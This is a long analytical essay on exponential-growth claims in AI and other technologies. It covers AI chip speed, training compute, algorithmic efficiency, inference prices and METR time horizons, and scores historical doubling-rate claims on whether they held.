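On November 17, 2016, Intel announced a line of AI chips based on technology from Nervana, a start-up it had acquired. Within three years, Intel aimed to train neural networks up to 100 times faster than with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia originally sold GPUs mainly for video games, but they had become the standard hardware for AI. Diane Bryant, who ran Intel's data-center business, promised a 100-fold increase in performance "before the end of the decade".

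A 100-fold gain in three years is a doubling every 5.4 months. Intel's plan included Flexpoint, a number format in which many numbers share one exponent, so the chip can use smaller arithmetic circuits. About a year after the announcement, HotHardware's *Intel's Nervana Neural Network Processor Aims To Beat The Teen Spirit Out* reported that Intel believed it was on track to exceed the goal by 2020.

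Intel didn't say which GPU it meant, but the leading one in November 2016 was Nvidia's P100. A list of AI chips from the research group Epoch AI gives the P100 a peak speed of 21 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A hundred times that would be 2,100 trillion.

| Chip | Released | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | Relative to P100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | April 2016 | 21 | 1 |
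| Nvidia A100 | March 2020 | 310 | 15 |
| Intel Gaudi2 | May 2022 | 450 | 21 |
| Nvidia B200 | March 2024 | 2,200 | 105 |
| Intel Gaudi3 | September 2024 | 1,700 | 81 |

No company's chip on the list reached 100 times the P100's speed before 2024. Intel's best chip in 2024 was still below that speed, and it came from a different product line, Habana.

Peak speed doesn't fully determine training time, because better software can make the same chip train faster and a company can use more chips. Intel could therefore have met its promise without a 100-fold gain in peak speed. Nvidia later reported that software alone had sped up training on the A100 by up to 2.5 times. Multiplying the A100's 15-fold advantage in peak speed by 2.5 gives about 38, a large gain for four years but well short of 100.

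### Where Nvidia's 1,000-fold gain came from

In January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law," according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia CEO says his AI chips are improving faster than Moore’s Law*. People usually support this claim with a 1,000-fold gain in a single chip's speed over ten years. That is about a doubling every year, a rate that has become known as Huang's law.

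Huang also made a much bigger claim in a conversation reported by The Decoder, calling AI's progress "easily Moore's law squared", with about 100,000-fold growth in a decade against 100-fold for Moore's law. But 100 squared is only 10,000, and the 100-fold figure assumes doubling every 18 months. Doubling every two years gives 32-fold growth in a decade, and squaring that gives about 1,000, which happens to match the single-chip figure. The 100,000-fold claim covers software and every other layer of the system as well as chips.

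Nvidia's chief scientist has published a breakdown of the single-chip figure. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, started from the K20X chip of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, and ended with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. These are speeds for running a finished AI model, known as inference, rather than for training one. Dally divided the gain into four factors, which multiply to exactly 1,000:

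- **Shorter numbers, about 16-fold.** The K20X used 32-bit numbers and the H100 can use 8-bit ones. The work in a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the length. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules of energy and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2.
- **Complex instructions, about 12.5-fold.** Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules however much arithmetic it triggers. A simple multiply-and-add uses only 1.5, so the overhead was 20 times the useful work. Newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and use 160 picojoules on arithmetic.
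- **Manufacturing, about 2.5-fold.** Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometer process to a 5-nanometer one.
- **Sparsity, about twofold.** If two of every four weights (the numbers a neural network learns) are zero, the chip can skip them. This helps only if the developer has prepared the network in that pattern.

By this account, smaller transistors alone would have doubled performance every seven and a half years. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* calls this a huge change from a generation ago, when Moore's law drove most of the progress.

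The published speeds of the same two chips give a different breakdown. The table combines Dally's figures with Epoch AI's.

| Chip and number format | Operations a second (trillions) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| K20X, 32-bit | 3.9 | – |
| H100, 32-bit | 67 | 17-fold |
| H100, 16-bit with block instructions | 990 | 15-fold |
| H100, 8-bit | 2,000 | 2-fold |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 4,000 | 2-fold |

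Speed on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose 17-fold, much more than the 2.5-fold gain Dally attributes to manufacturing. The difference is probably due to larger chips that draw more power, and to interactions among the four factors, which make any division between them partly arbitrary. By either figure, a program that needed 32-bit numbers throughout would not benefit from most of the 1,000-fold gain.

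Neural networks can usually tolerate a lot of rounding, so developers can get faster results from the same chip by switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. This speedup is real, but forecasters can't assume it will continue indefinitely, because the number of bits can only be reduced so far.

### How much of the gain can happen again

In a talk posted in June 2026, Dally updated his figure to a 5,000-fold speedup in Nvidia's GPUs over 12 years, which is still a doubling every year (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026). The gain now came partly from 4-bit numbers and from packages that join several pieces of silicon. The length of the numbers can halve only twice more before it reaches a single bit, and accuracy already suffers at 4 bits. According to Dally's 2023 slides, rounding to an ordinary 4-bit integer can change a value by up to 33%, though spacing the available values logarithmically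 cuts the worst error to 9%.

Joining more silicon in one package is similar to how disk makers added disks to a drive. It makes the product faster, but each extra piece costs money and uses power. Complex instructions can add little more efficiency. Overhead is now 30 picojoules for every 160 spent on arithmetic, so removing it completely would improve the chip's efficiency by less than 20%.

A rough estimate of the gains remaining after the H100 assumes that number lengths halve once, from 8 bits to 4, instruction overhead disappears, and sparsity provides another factor of two. It also assumes that everything else improves over ten years by between 2.5-fold, Dally's figure for manufacturing, and 17-fold, the rise in 32-bit speed. The total gain is then between 12-fold and 82-fold, a doubling every 19 to 33 months. Nvidia claims to have already achieved about fivefold of that. Yearly doubling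 for the whole decade would therefore need other sources of improvement.

Dally is confident that the trend will continue, and has some evidence. An experimental Nvidia chip performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's figure, using the same 5-nanometer generation of manufacturing technology. But it used 4-bit numbers, ran at a very low voltage, and had an area of only 0.153 square millimeters. Some of the tenfold gain therefore came from using 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia has since done in its products.

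### Speed and price at a fixed number length

Independent researchers usually avoid the problem of changing number formats by using one throughout. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers for this reason. Epoch AI found that speed on 16-bit numbers had grown 36% a year across AI chips, slightly slower than Moore's law, with a similar trend for 32-bit numbers.

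The result depends on which number format is used for the comparison. From the K20X in 2012 to the Blackwell Ultra in 2025, the 32-bit speed of Nvidia's chips rose only about 20-fold. This understates progress, because Nvidia had little reason to improve 32-bit arithmetic once its main customers had stopped relying on it. A fairer comparison starts with the V100 of 2017, which already had block instructions for 16-bit numbers. The Blackwell Ultra, released eight years later, is about 20 times as fast in that format.

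| Measure | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's single-chip figure, any format | 2012–2022 | 100% | 1.0 years |
| Nvidia chips, 32-bit | 2012–2025 | 27% | 2.9 years |
| Nvidia chips, 16-bit with block instructions | 2017–2025 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| AI chips in general, 16-bit | Epoch AI's trend | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
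| Moore's law | – | 41% | 2.0 years |

The last measure before Moore's law comes from a separate Epoch AI study, which divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, after inflation. It multiplies operations by the length of the numbers, so a chip does not score higher for running twice as fast on numbers half as long. The 49% is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a forecast based on either period alone would have been badly wrong.

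An older comparison in the same study gives a similar rate over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, doubling every 21 months. Earlier Epoch AI research found slower growth, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.46 years for GPUs in general.

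Peak speed also leaves out memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the amount of memory on a chip and the rate at which the chip can read it had each doubled only about every four years. A chip with faster arithmetic may therefore spend more of its time waiting for data. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from main memory also takes 640 picojoules, about 200 times as much energy as multiplying two such numbers.

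Tests on real tasks can nevertheless show rapid gains. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train standard networks, Nvidia reported a speedup of up to 6.7-fold in two and a half years, or a doubling every 11 months. That figure is the best result from eight tests, and it reflects better software as well as new chips. TechSpot reports a more extreme claim from January 2025, that Nvidia's latest "superchip" system was over 30 times as fast at inference as its predecessor. In Epoch AI's data, the 16-bit speed of a GPU rose 2.5-fold between those generations. The rest of the claimed gain has to come from lower-precision numbers, faster connections, software and the choice of task.

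Special-purpose chips have done much better this time than they did in the 1980s. In Epoch AI's sales data, Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for neural networks, offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This overstates Google's advantage, because the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes a large profit. But the market is now large enough to support specialized designs. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 140 times what Japan spent on the whole Fifth Generation project, before adjusting for inflation.

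### Three periods, three verdicts

The Fifth Generation project reached the low end of its target speed range, using about half the planned number of processors in its largest machine. Its claimed rate of improvement, a quadrupling of processor speed every three years, didn't last, because the next workstation took four years to improve two- to threefold. The project ended without producing the intended outcome, computers that put stored knowledge to practical use.

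Intel missed both the rate of improvement and the date it had promised. Measured by peak speed, the 100-fold gain came from Nvidia, more than three years after the end of 2020.

Huang's law passes the first test if it describes peak inference speed in whichever format is fastest, but it fails at every fixed number length in the table. Dally based the 1,000-fold figure he published in 2023 on a ten-year record, so to pass the second test the rate has to last until 2033. It was still holding in mid-2026, but partly because of 4-bit numbers, which can't be shortened much further. The third test doesn't apply, because Huang gave no dated outcome when he compared the rate with Moore's law. Performance per dollar matters more to someone planning a large training run. The best current estimate of its growth is 49% a year, with a margin of error that includes the 41% of Moore's law.

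## AI training and abilities: compute, efficiency and time horizons

Chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, too slowly to explain the growth rates that AI forecasters use. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the length of task that AI can complete has lately grown about tenfold a year. Larger budgets and better methods explain much of the difference. OpenAI's 2018 claim about training compute failed almost immediately after publication. A 2025 claim about task length has so far been too low. DNA sequencing also improved much faster than its earlier trend, but only for about four years.

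### Compute doubling every 3.4 months

The 3.4-month doubling time in *AI and compute* amounts to 11.5-fold growth a year. The series ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI concluded that, as long as the trend continued, people should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities".

Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that this growth in training compute could not last long, because training runs would quickly become unaffordable. If hardware improved by 41% a year, in line with Moore's law, spending would have to grow 8.2-fold a year to sustain the trend. The cost of a single training run, starting from $5 million in 2018, would then reach the world's trillion-dollar hardware budget in 2024.

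The trend ended much earlier than that. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* compared the largest training runs of 2018 to 2021 with OpenAI's chart and found that compute had doubled less than once in three years, while the trend implied about ten doublings. One likely reason is that OpenAI's series ended on an unusually large run, which made earlier growth look faster than it was.

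Growth in training compute later resumed at a slower rate. Researchers who went on to found Epoch AI estimated that compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and later put growth for the largest language models since 2020 at about fivefold a year.

| Doubling time | Growth a year | Growth in six years |
|---|---|---|
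| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 11.5-fold | 2.4 million-fold |
| 5.7 months (2012–2022) | 4.3-fold | 6,300-fold |
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.4-fold | 8-fold |

The slower rate is still far above Moore's law, but most of the growth comes from higher spending. Cottier and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year over the same period, other factors account for the remaining 1.9-fold a year. Cheaper chips explain most of that, and shorter number formats and better use of the chips probably explain the rest.

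Costs that grow 2.4-fold a year reach the same trillion-dollar limit in 2032 instead of 2024.

### Getting more from the same compute

Developers also find ways to reach a given result with less computation. In OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked the least compute needed each year to match AlexNet's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. By 2019, seven years after AlexNet, a newer network needed 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period.

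Language models have no such obvious fixed point, because few developers retrain a new design to match an old score. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain statistically. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text, and fitted an equation for the prediction error L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The equation uses "effective" values of N and D, which are the real values multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year. If a 2023 model has a lower error than its size and training text would have allowed in 2012, the fit attributes the difference to better methods. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

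Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind this figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They estimated that the earlier work implied a total gain of 22,000-fold. When they removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than tenfold. Other innovations described in the literature multiplied that by less than ten, for a total under 100-fold.

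Most of the missing gain depends on scale. Suppose an old method's error falls with compute C as C^(−a) and a new method's falls as C^(−b), where b is larger. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the saving grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20% larger than a, every 1,000-fold increase in compute quadruples the saving. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in the switch from LSTMs, the leading language networks of the mid-2010s, to transformers, the design behind today's models. Including the effect of scale, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

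| Estimate | What stays fixed | Saving a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Image-recognition accuracy | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Same | Under 1.5-fold | Over 20 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with scale | Same | 2.2-fold | 10 months |

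All the estimates except the one for small models are clearly faster than Moore's law, and that one could be slightly faster, since its upper limit is 52% a year. But the faster estimates for language depend heavily on a one-time switch by developers and on training runs that kept growing. A forecaster who multiplies growth in compute by growth in efficiency therefore partly counts the same thing twice. If compute budgets stopped growing, some of the measured efficiency gain would stop too.

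### The price of a given ability

Inference prices have fallen faster than training requirements. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of several tests. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The fastest declines covered only the most recent year or so, which makes them the least likely to last.

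*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a narrower range. It estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. To try to isolate technical progress, the paper used only open models, which sell at close to cost because many companies can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for training, where the compute needed halved every eight months.

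Much of the fall in prices therefore comes from cheaper chips, competition and thinner margins. Prices can also fall quickly just after a model reaches a new level of ability, as rivals catch up with a company that had been able to set its price without competition. Buyers who always want the best model may not save money, because the newest models often use more computation for each answer.

Altman's figure of tenfold a year, from his February 2025 essay, is at the top of one range and near the bottom of the other. It was a fair description of prices at the time.

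### How METR measures a time horizon

Compute and prices are inputs, whereas METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to measure what the systems can do, in units a layperson can understand. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and engineers to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve of success against task length. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

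p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k describes how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h × 4^(−1/k), which is always shorter.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. When AI models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

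METR published its first time-horizon estimates in March 2025. According to a review of METR's paper, they ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That 1,500-fold growth in six years works out to a doubling every 6.8 months, which agrees with METR's headline figure of seven.

### What the trends predicted for November 2026

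Estimates of the doubling time soon got shorter. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's January 2026 revision gave 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. In February 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

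METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table uses a 40-hour working week and projects the two main trends from two earlier models to November 2026.

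| Starting point | Horizon then | Predicted at 7 months | Predicted at 4.3 months | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 50 minutes | 7 hours | 25 hours | About 40 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 hours | 16 hours | 35 hours | About 40 hours |

The time horizon grew about 48-fold in the 21 months from February 2025, doubling every 3.8 months. Extrapolating the earlier trend of doubling every seven months gives a sixth of the reported figure. Extrapolating the 4.3-month doubling trend also gives too low a figure, though by much less.

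Forecasters who knew about the speed-up underestimated it too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026 for the longest AI time horizon at the end of that year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

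Some news coverage misstates how much the trend changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which would lead readers to conclude that progress had hardly sped up.

### How wide the error bars are

The 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest estimated rate. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks and that METR often guessed how long people would need for them. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

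The November update added much longer tasks, but the times humans need to complete them are still estimates. If the 40-hour figure has the same relative error as the one for Opus 4.6, it could be as low as 18 hours. That is well above the 7 hours that the original trend predicted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but below the 25 hours predicted by the 4.3-month trend. The data therefore don't show that the latest growth is faster than the 4.3-month trend.

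The doubling time is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Errors as large as the usual differences between people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that changes all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they double.

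The slope could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and growth would be even faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

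The leading models crossed this easy range between about mid-2022 and late 2024, according to the seven-month trend. The choice of scale may explain some of the apparent speed-up in those years. It doesn't explain the even faster growth in 2025 and 2026, when horizons were already beyond 30 minutes.

### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

METR's original tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program could check the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It has also found that models succeed much less often when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

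The November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Neither result can show a trend, because METR has no long series of earlier scores to compare them with.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam finds that a projection of 26.7 hours for September 2026 is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which are about 12 and 9 minutes at an 80% success rate. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

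This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam's projections are converted from a general index of AI ability, not measured by METR. METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than the company's own engineers would. Naam also addresses the objection that some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone to complete, and each of these would count against the AI. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold gap, so a working week on METR's tasks shouldn't be read as a working week of an engineer's job.

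### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws on many more benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using the scores of many models, so it can compare two models even if they have no benchmarks in common. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

The index's zero point is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius, so its percentage growth is meaningless and can't be compared with Moore's law. The index can still show whether progress has sped up. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. In a September 2026 update, the rate since September 2024 was about 14 points a year.

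The November 2026 scores were above this trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. A rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have led to a score of about 167.5. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 6.5 points more than that, which put it about five and a half months ahead of the trend.

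A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Acceleration or a change of slope

Estimates of the doubling time for METR's horizon have fallen from 210 days historically to 185, then 135, and then about 110 in November 2026. A single change of slope would produce much the same sequence as superexponential growth, because the estimates cover overlapping periods of different lengths and each later one contains fewer of the slow early years.

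The estimated doubling time was about 3.6 months in both February and November 2026, which suggests it is no longer shrinking. The February estimate came with a forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a large share of compute budgets and could no longer expand so easily. This slowdown hasn't happened yet.

METR tested which curve best fitted the growth in time horizons, using models up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential and reaches infinity at a definite date. The test predates most of the fast period, so it provides little evidence about growth since then.

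The Epoch index suggests a change at about the same time, in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. This match in timing makes a single change of slope fairly convincing, although the two measures share some models and draw on similar tests.

The evidence for a second change, in late 2025, is weaker. METR examined Anthropic's research and concluded that the company's models had since improved about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) on the Epoch index as between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

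A separate test of how hard a problem models can solve without writing out any reasoning also found a jump in 2026. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so it passed the level predicted for 2028 about two years early. The estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra is close to the top of the scale on those problems.

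The trend in these records probably steepened in 2024 and may have steepened again since late 2025. Two increases in two years would be the start of an accelerating pattern, but a forecaster couldn't confidently fit a superexponential curve to them. Another year at a 3.6-month doubling time would favor a single change in slope over continuing acceleration.

### Which tests apply so far

| Claim | True when made? | Did the rate last? |
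|---|---|---|
| Training compute doubles every 3.4 months (2018) | Yes, for the runs OpenAI chose | No, it had to last until about 2024 |
| The price of a given ability falls tenfold a year (2025) | Yes, on many tests | Unsettled, the estimates end in 2025 |
| Time horizon doubles every 7 months (2025) | Yes | Growth has been faster so far, but the period runs to 2031 |
| Time horizon grows tenfold a year (February 2026) | Yes, since 2024 | So far, but the period runs to early 2028 |

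Only the 2025 METR paper predicted a specific outcome by a date. It projected that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long projects by about 2030. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings above the November figure. METR's horizon would reach that length in mid-2027 at the current rate and in early 2028 at the original rate, so it will probably do so before 2030. But the prediction is about real projects, and the internal figures from OpenAI and Google for those are still in minutes.

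## What the cases have in common and how claims are selected

The table lists the 19 claims from these cases that included a metric and a rate. Two of them, on batteries and on disk density in 2009, put growth at about the pace of Moore's law, not above it. Doubling times are in months, and "none" means the speaker gave no outcome with a date.

| Claim | Date | Claimed doubling time | Doubling time afterwards | True when made? | Did the rate last? | Outcome on time? |
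|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog processors (Furukawa) | By 1993 | 18 | 24–32 (whole project) | No | No | No |
| Internet traffic (US Commerce Department) | 1998 | 3.3 | 11–13 | No | No | No |
| Internet traffic (Coffman and Odlyzko) | 1998 | Under 24 | 11–13 | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Fusion triple product (Hoang and Jacquinot) | 2004 | 22 | No growth | On average | No | No |
| Disk density (Kryder's law) | 2005 | 18 | 56 | Yes | No | No |
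| Fiber capacity (Forbes) | 2005 | 9 | Not known | Unclear | No | None |
| Disk density (Kryder and Kim) | 2009 | 25 | 88 (from 2012) | Yes | No | No |
| Batteries (Agassi) | By 2011 | 24 | 48 | No | No | No |
| Sequencing cost (NHGRI) | About 2011 | Under 24 | 15 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Annealer qubits (Jurvetson) | 2012 | 12 | 24 | Roughly | No | No |
| Sequencing data (Stephens and colleagues) | 2015 | 7 | About 20 | On average | No | Unclear |
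| AI training speed (Intel) | 2016 | 5.4 | 16 | Forecast | No | No |
| AI training compute (OpenAI) | 2018 | 3.4 | Over 36 (to 2021) | Yes | No | None |
| Quantum chips (Neven) | 2019 | Doubly exponential | 31 (qubits) | Unclear | Unclear | Narrowly |
| Quantum volume (Honeywell) | 2020 | 3.6 | 3.5 | Forecast | Yes | None |
| AI chip speed (Dally) | 2023 | 12 | 12 | In the fastest format | Open | None |
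| Price of AI ability (Altman) | 2025 | 3.6 | No later figures | Yes | Open | None |
| AI time horizon (METR) | 2025 | 7 | 3.8 | Yes | Open | Open |
| AI time horizon, tenfold a year | 2026 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Yes | Open | None |

Counting only the entries with a definite answer, and treating "roughly", "on average", "probably" and the like as passes, gives:

| Test | Passed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
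| True when made | 12 of 15 | 80% | 55–93% |
| Rate lasted | 3 of 14 | 21% | 8–48% |
| Outcome on time | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which is standard for small counts. The method requires the claims to be independent, but disk density, sequencing and internet traffic each appear twice, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Most speakers stated the rate correctly at the time. For eight claims that were true when made, we also know whether the rate lasted. It did in only two of them (25%, with an interval of 7% to 59%).

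With so few cases, each scoring judgment matters a lot. Agassi invoked Moore's law but forecast that costs would halve only every five years. Scoring the claim on that rate instead of on Moore's law would raise the count for duration to 4 of 14.

All four open claims concern AI. Leaving them out probably biases the count towards failure, because a claimed rate can fail in its first year but can't pass until the whole period is over. METR's 2025 claim, for example, could already have failed but can't pass before 2031. The count would be 7 of 18 (39%) if all four eventually pass and 3 of 18 (17%) if all four fail.

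### Why the rates ended

The eleven claims that failed on duration sort roughly by main cause:

| Main cause | Claims | Warning at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The figure was already false | Prolog processors, traffic doubling every 100 days, batteries | Other measurements, or the speaker's own numbers, contradicted it |
| Physical limit | Disk density (both claims), fiber capacity | Engineers had estimated the limits |
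| Rising cost of each step | Fusion, AI training compute | The costs of the next machines were roughly known |
| One-time step | Sequencing data | The change of method was well known, and growth had already slowed |
| No clear cause | Annealer qubits, Intel's training speed | None in particular |

Nine of the eleven therefore came with some warning, but claims that held came with warnings too, which makes the warnings less useful. Sequencing centers were in the middle of a one-time switch when NHGRI compared their costs with Moore's law, and the lead still lasted long enough for the claim to hold. Kryder and Kim expected flash memory to reach its limits before 2020, but its makers found a way around them.

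A warning that a trend will end is most useful when it gives a latest possible date. Dividing the distance to a limit by the claimed rate gives such a date. By this calculation, fiber had to reach its limit within a few years, and training compute would have exhausted the world's hardware budget by 2024. Growth in training compute stopped well before then, so a trend can end much earlier than the calculated date.

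One-time steps may matter more than the table suggests. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues modeled technologies as making sudden jumps separated by flat periods. They estimated that optical storage improved about 3.6-fold in a typical jump and that the next jump came nearly 11 years later. Measuring only the year of a jump would have given a doubling time of six or seven months, when the long-run figure was about six years. The jump model predicted the last five years of data better than an exponential curve did.

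### Metrics that flatter

A flattering metric does a different kind of damage. The rate can last for years without bringing the outcome much closer.

For example, IBM researchers wrote in *The Future of Computing* (2019) that they aimed to double quantum volume every year, and compared their roadmap with Moore's law. But each doubling takes only one more usable qubit, so the goal amounted to adding one a year. Quantinuum's quantum volume rose from 8 million to 33.5 million in the months after it completed its five-year promise in May 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Quantinuum Trims the Timeline for Quantum Computing*, and that increase took two more usable qubits.

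Quantinuum said in May 2025 that it had chosen quantum volume partly because it is "not gameable". The score is hard to raise without building a better machine, but the size of the increase is a poor measure of usefulness. In November 2026 the company advised customers to judge quantum computers "by outcomes, not headline metrics".

Fusion's triple product can also overstate progress when the plasma is cold. Wurzel and Hsu report that MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, has reached a triple product above 10 × 10^20 keV·s/m³, higher than any tokamak, but at a temperature of only 2.6 keV.

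### What the lasting claims had in common

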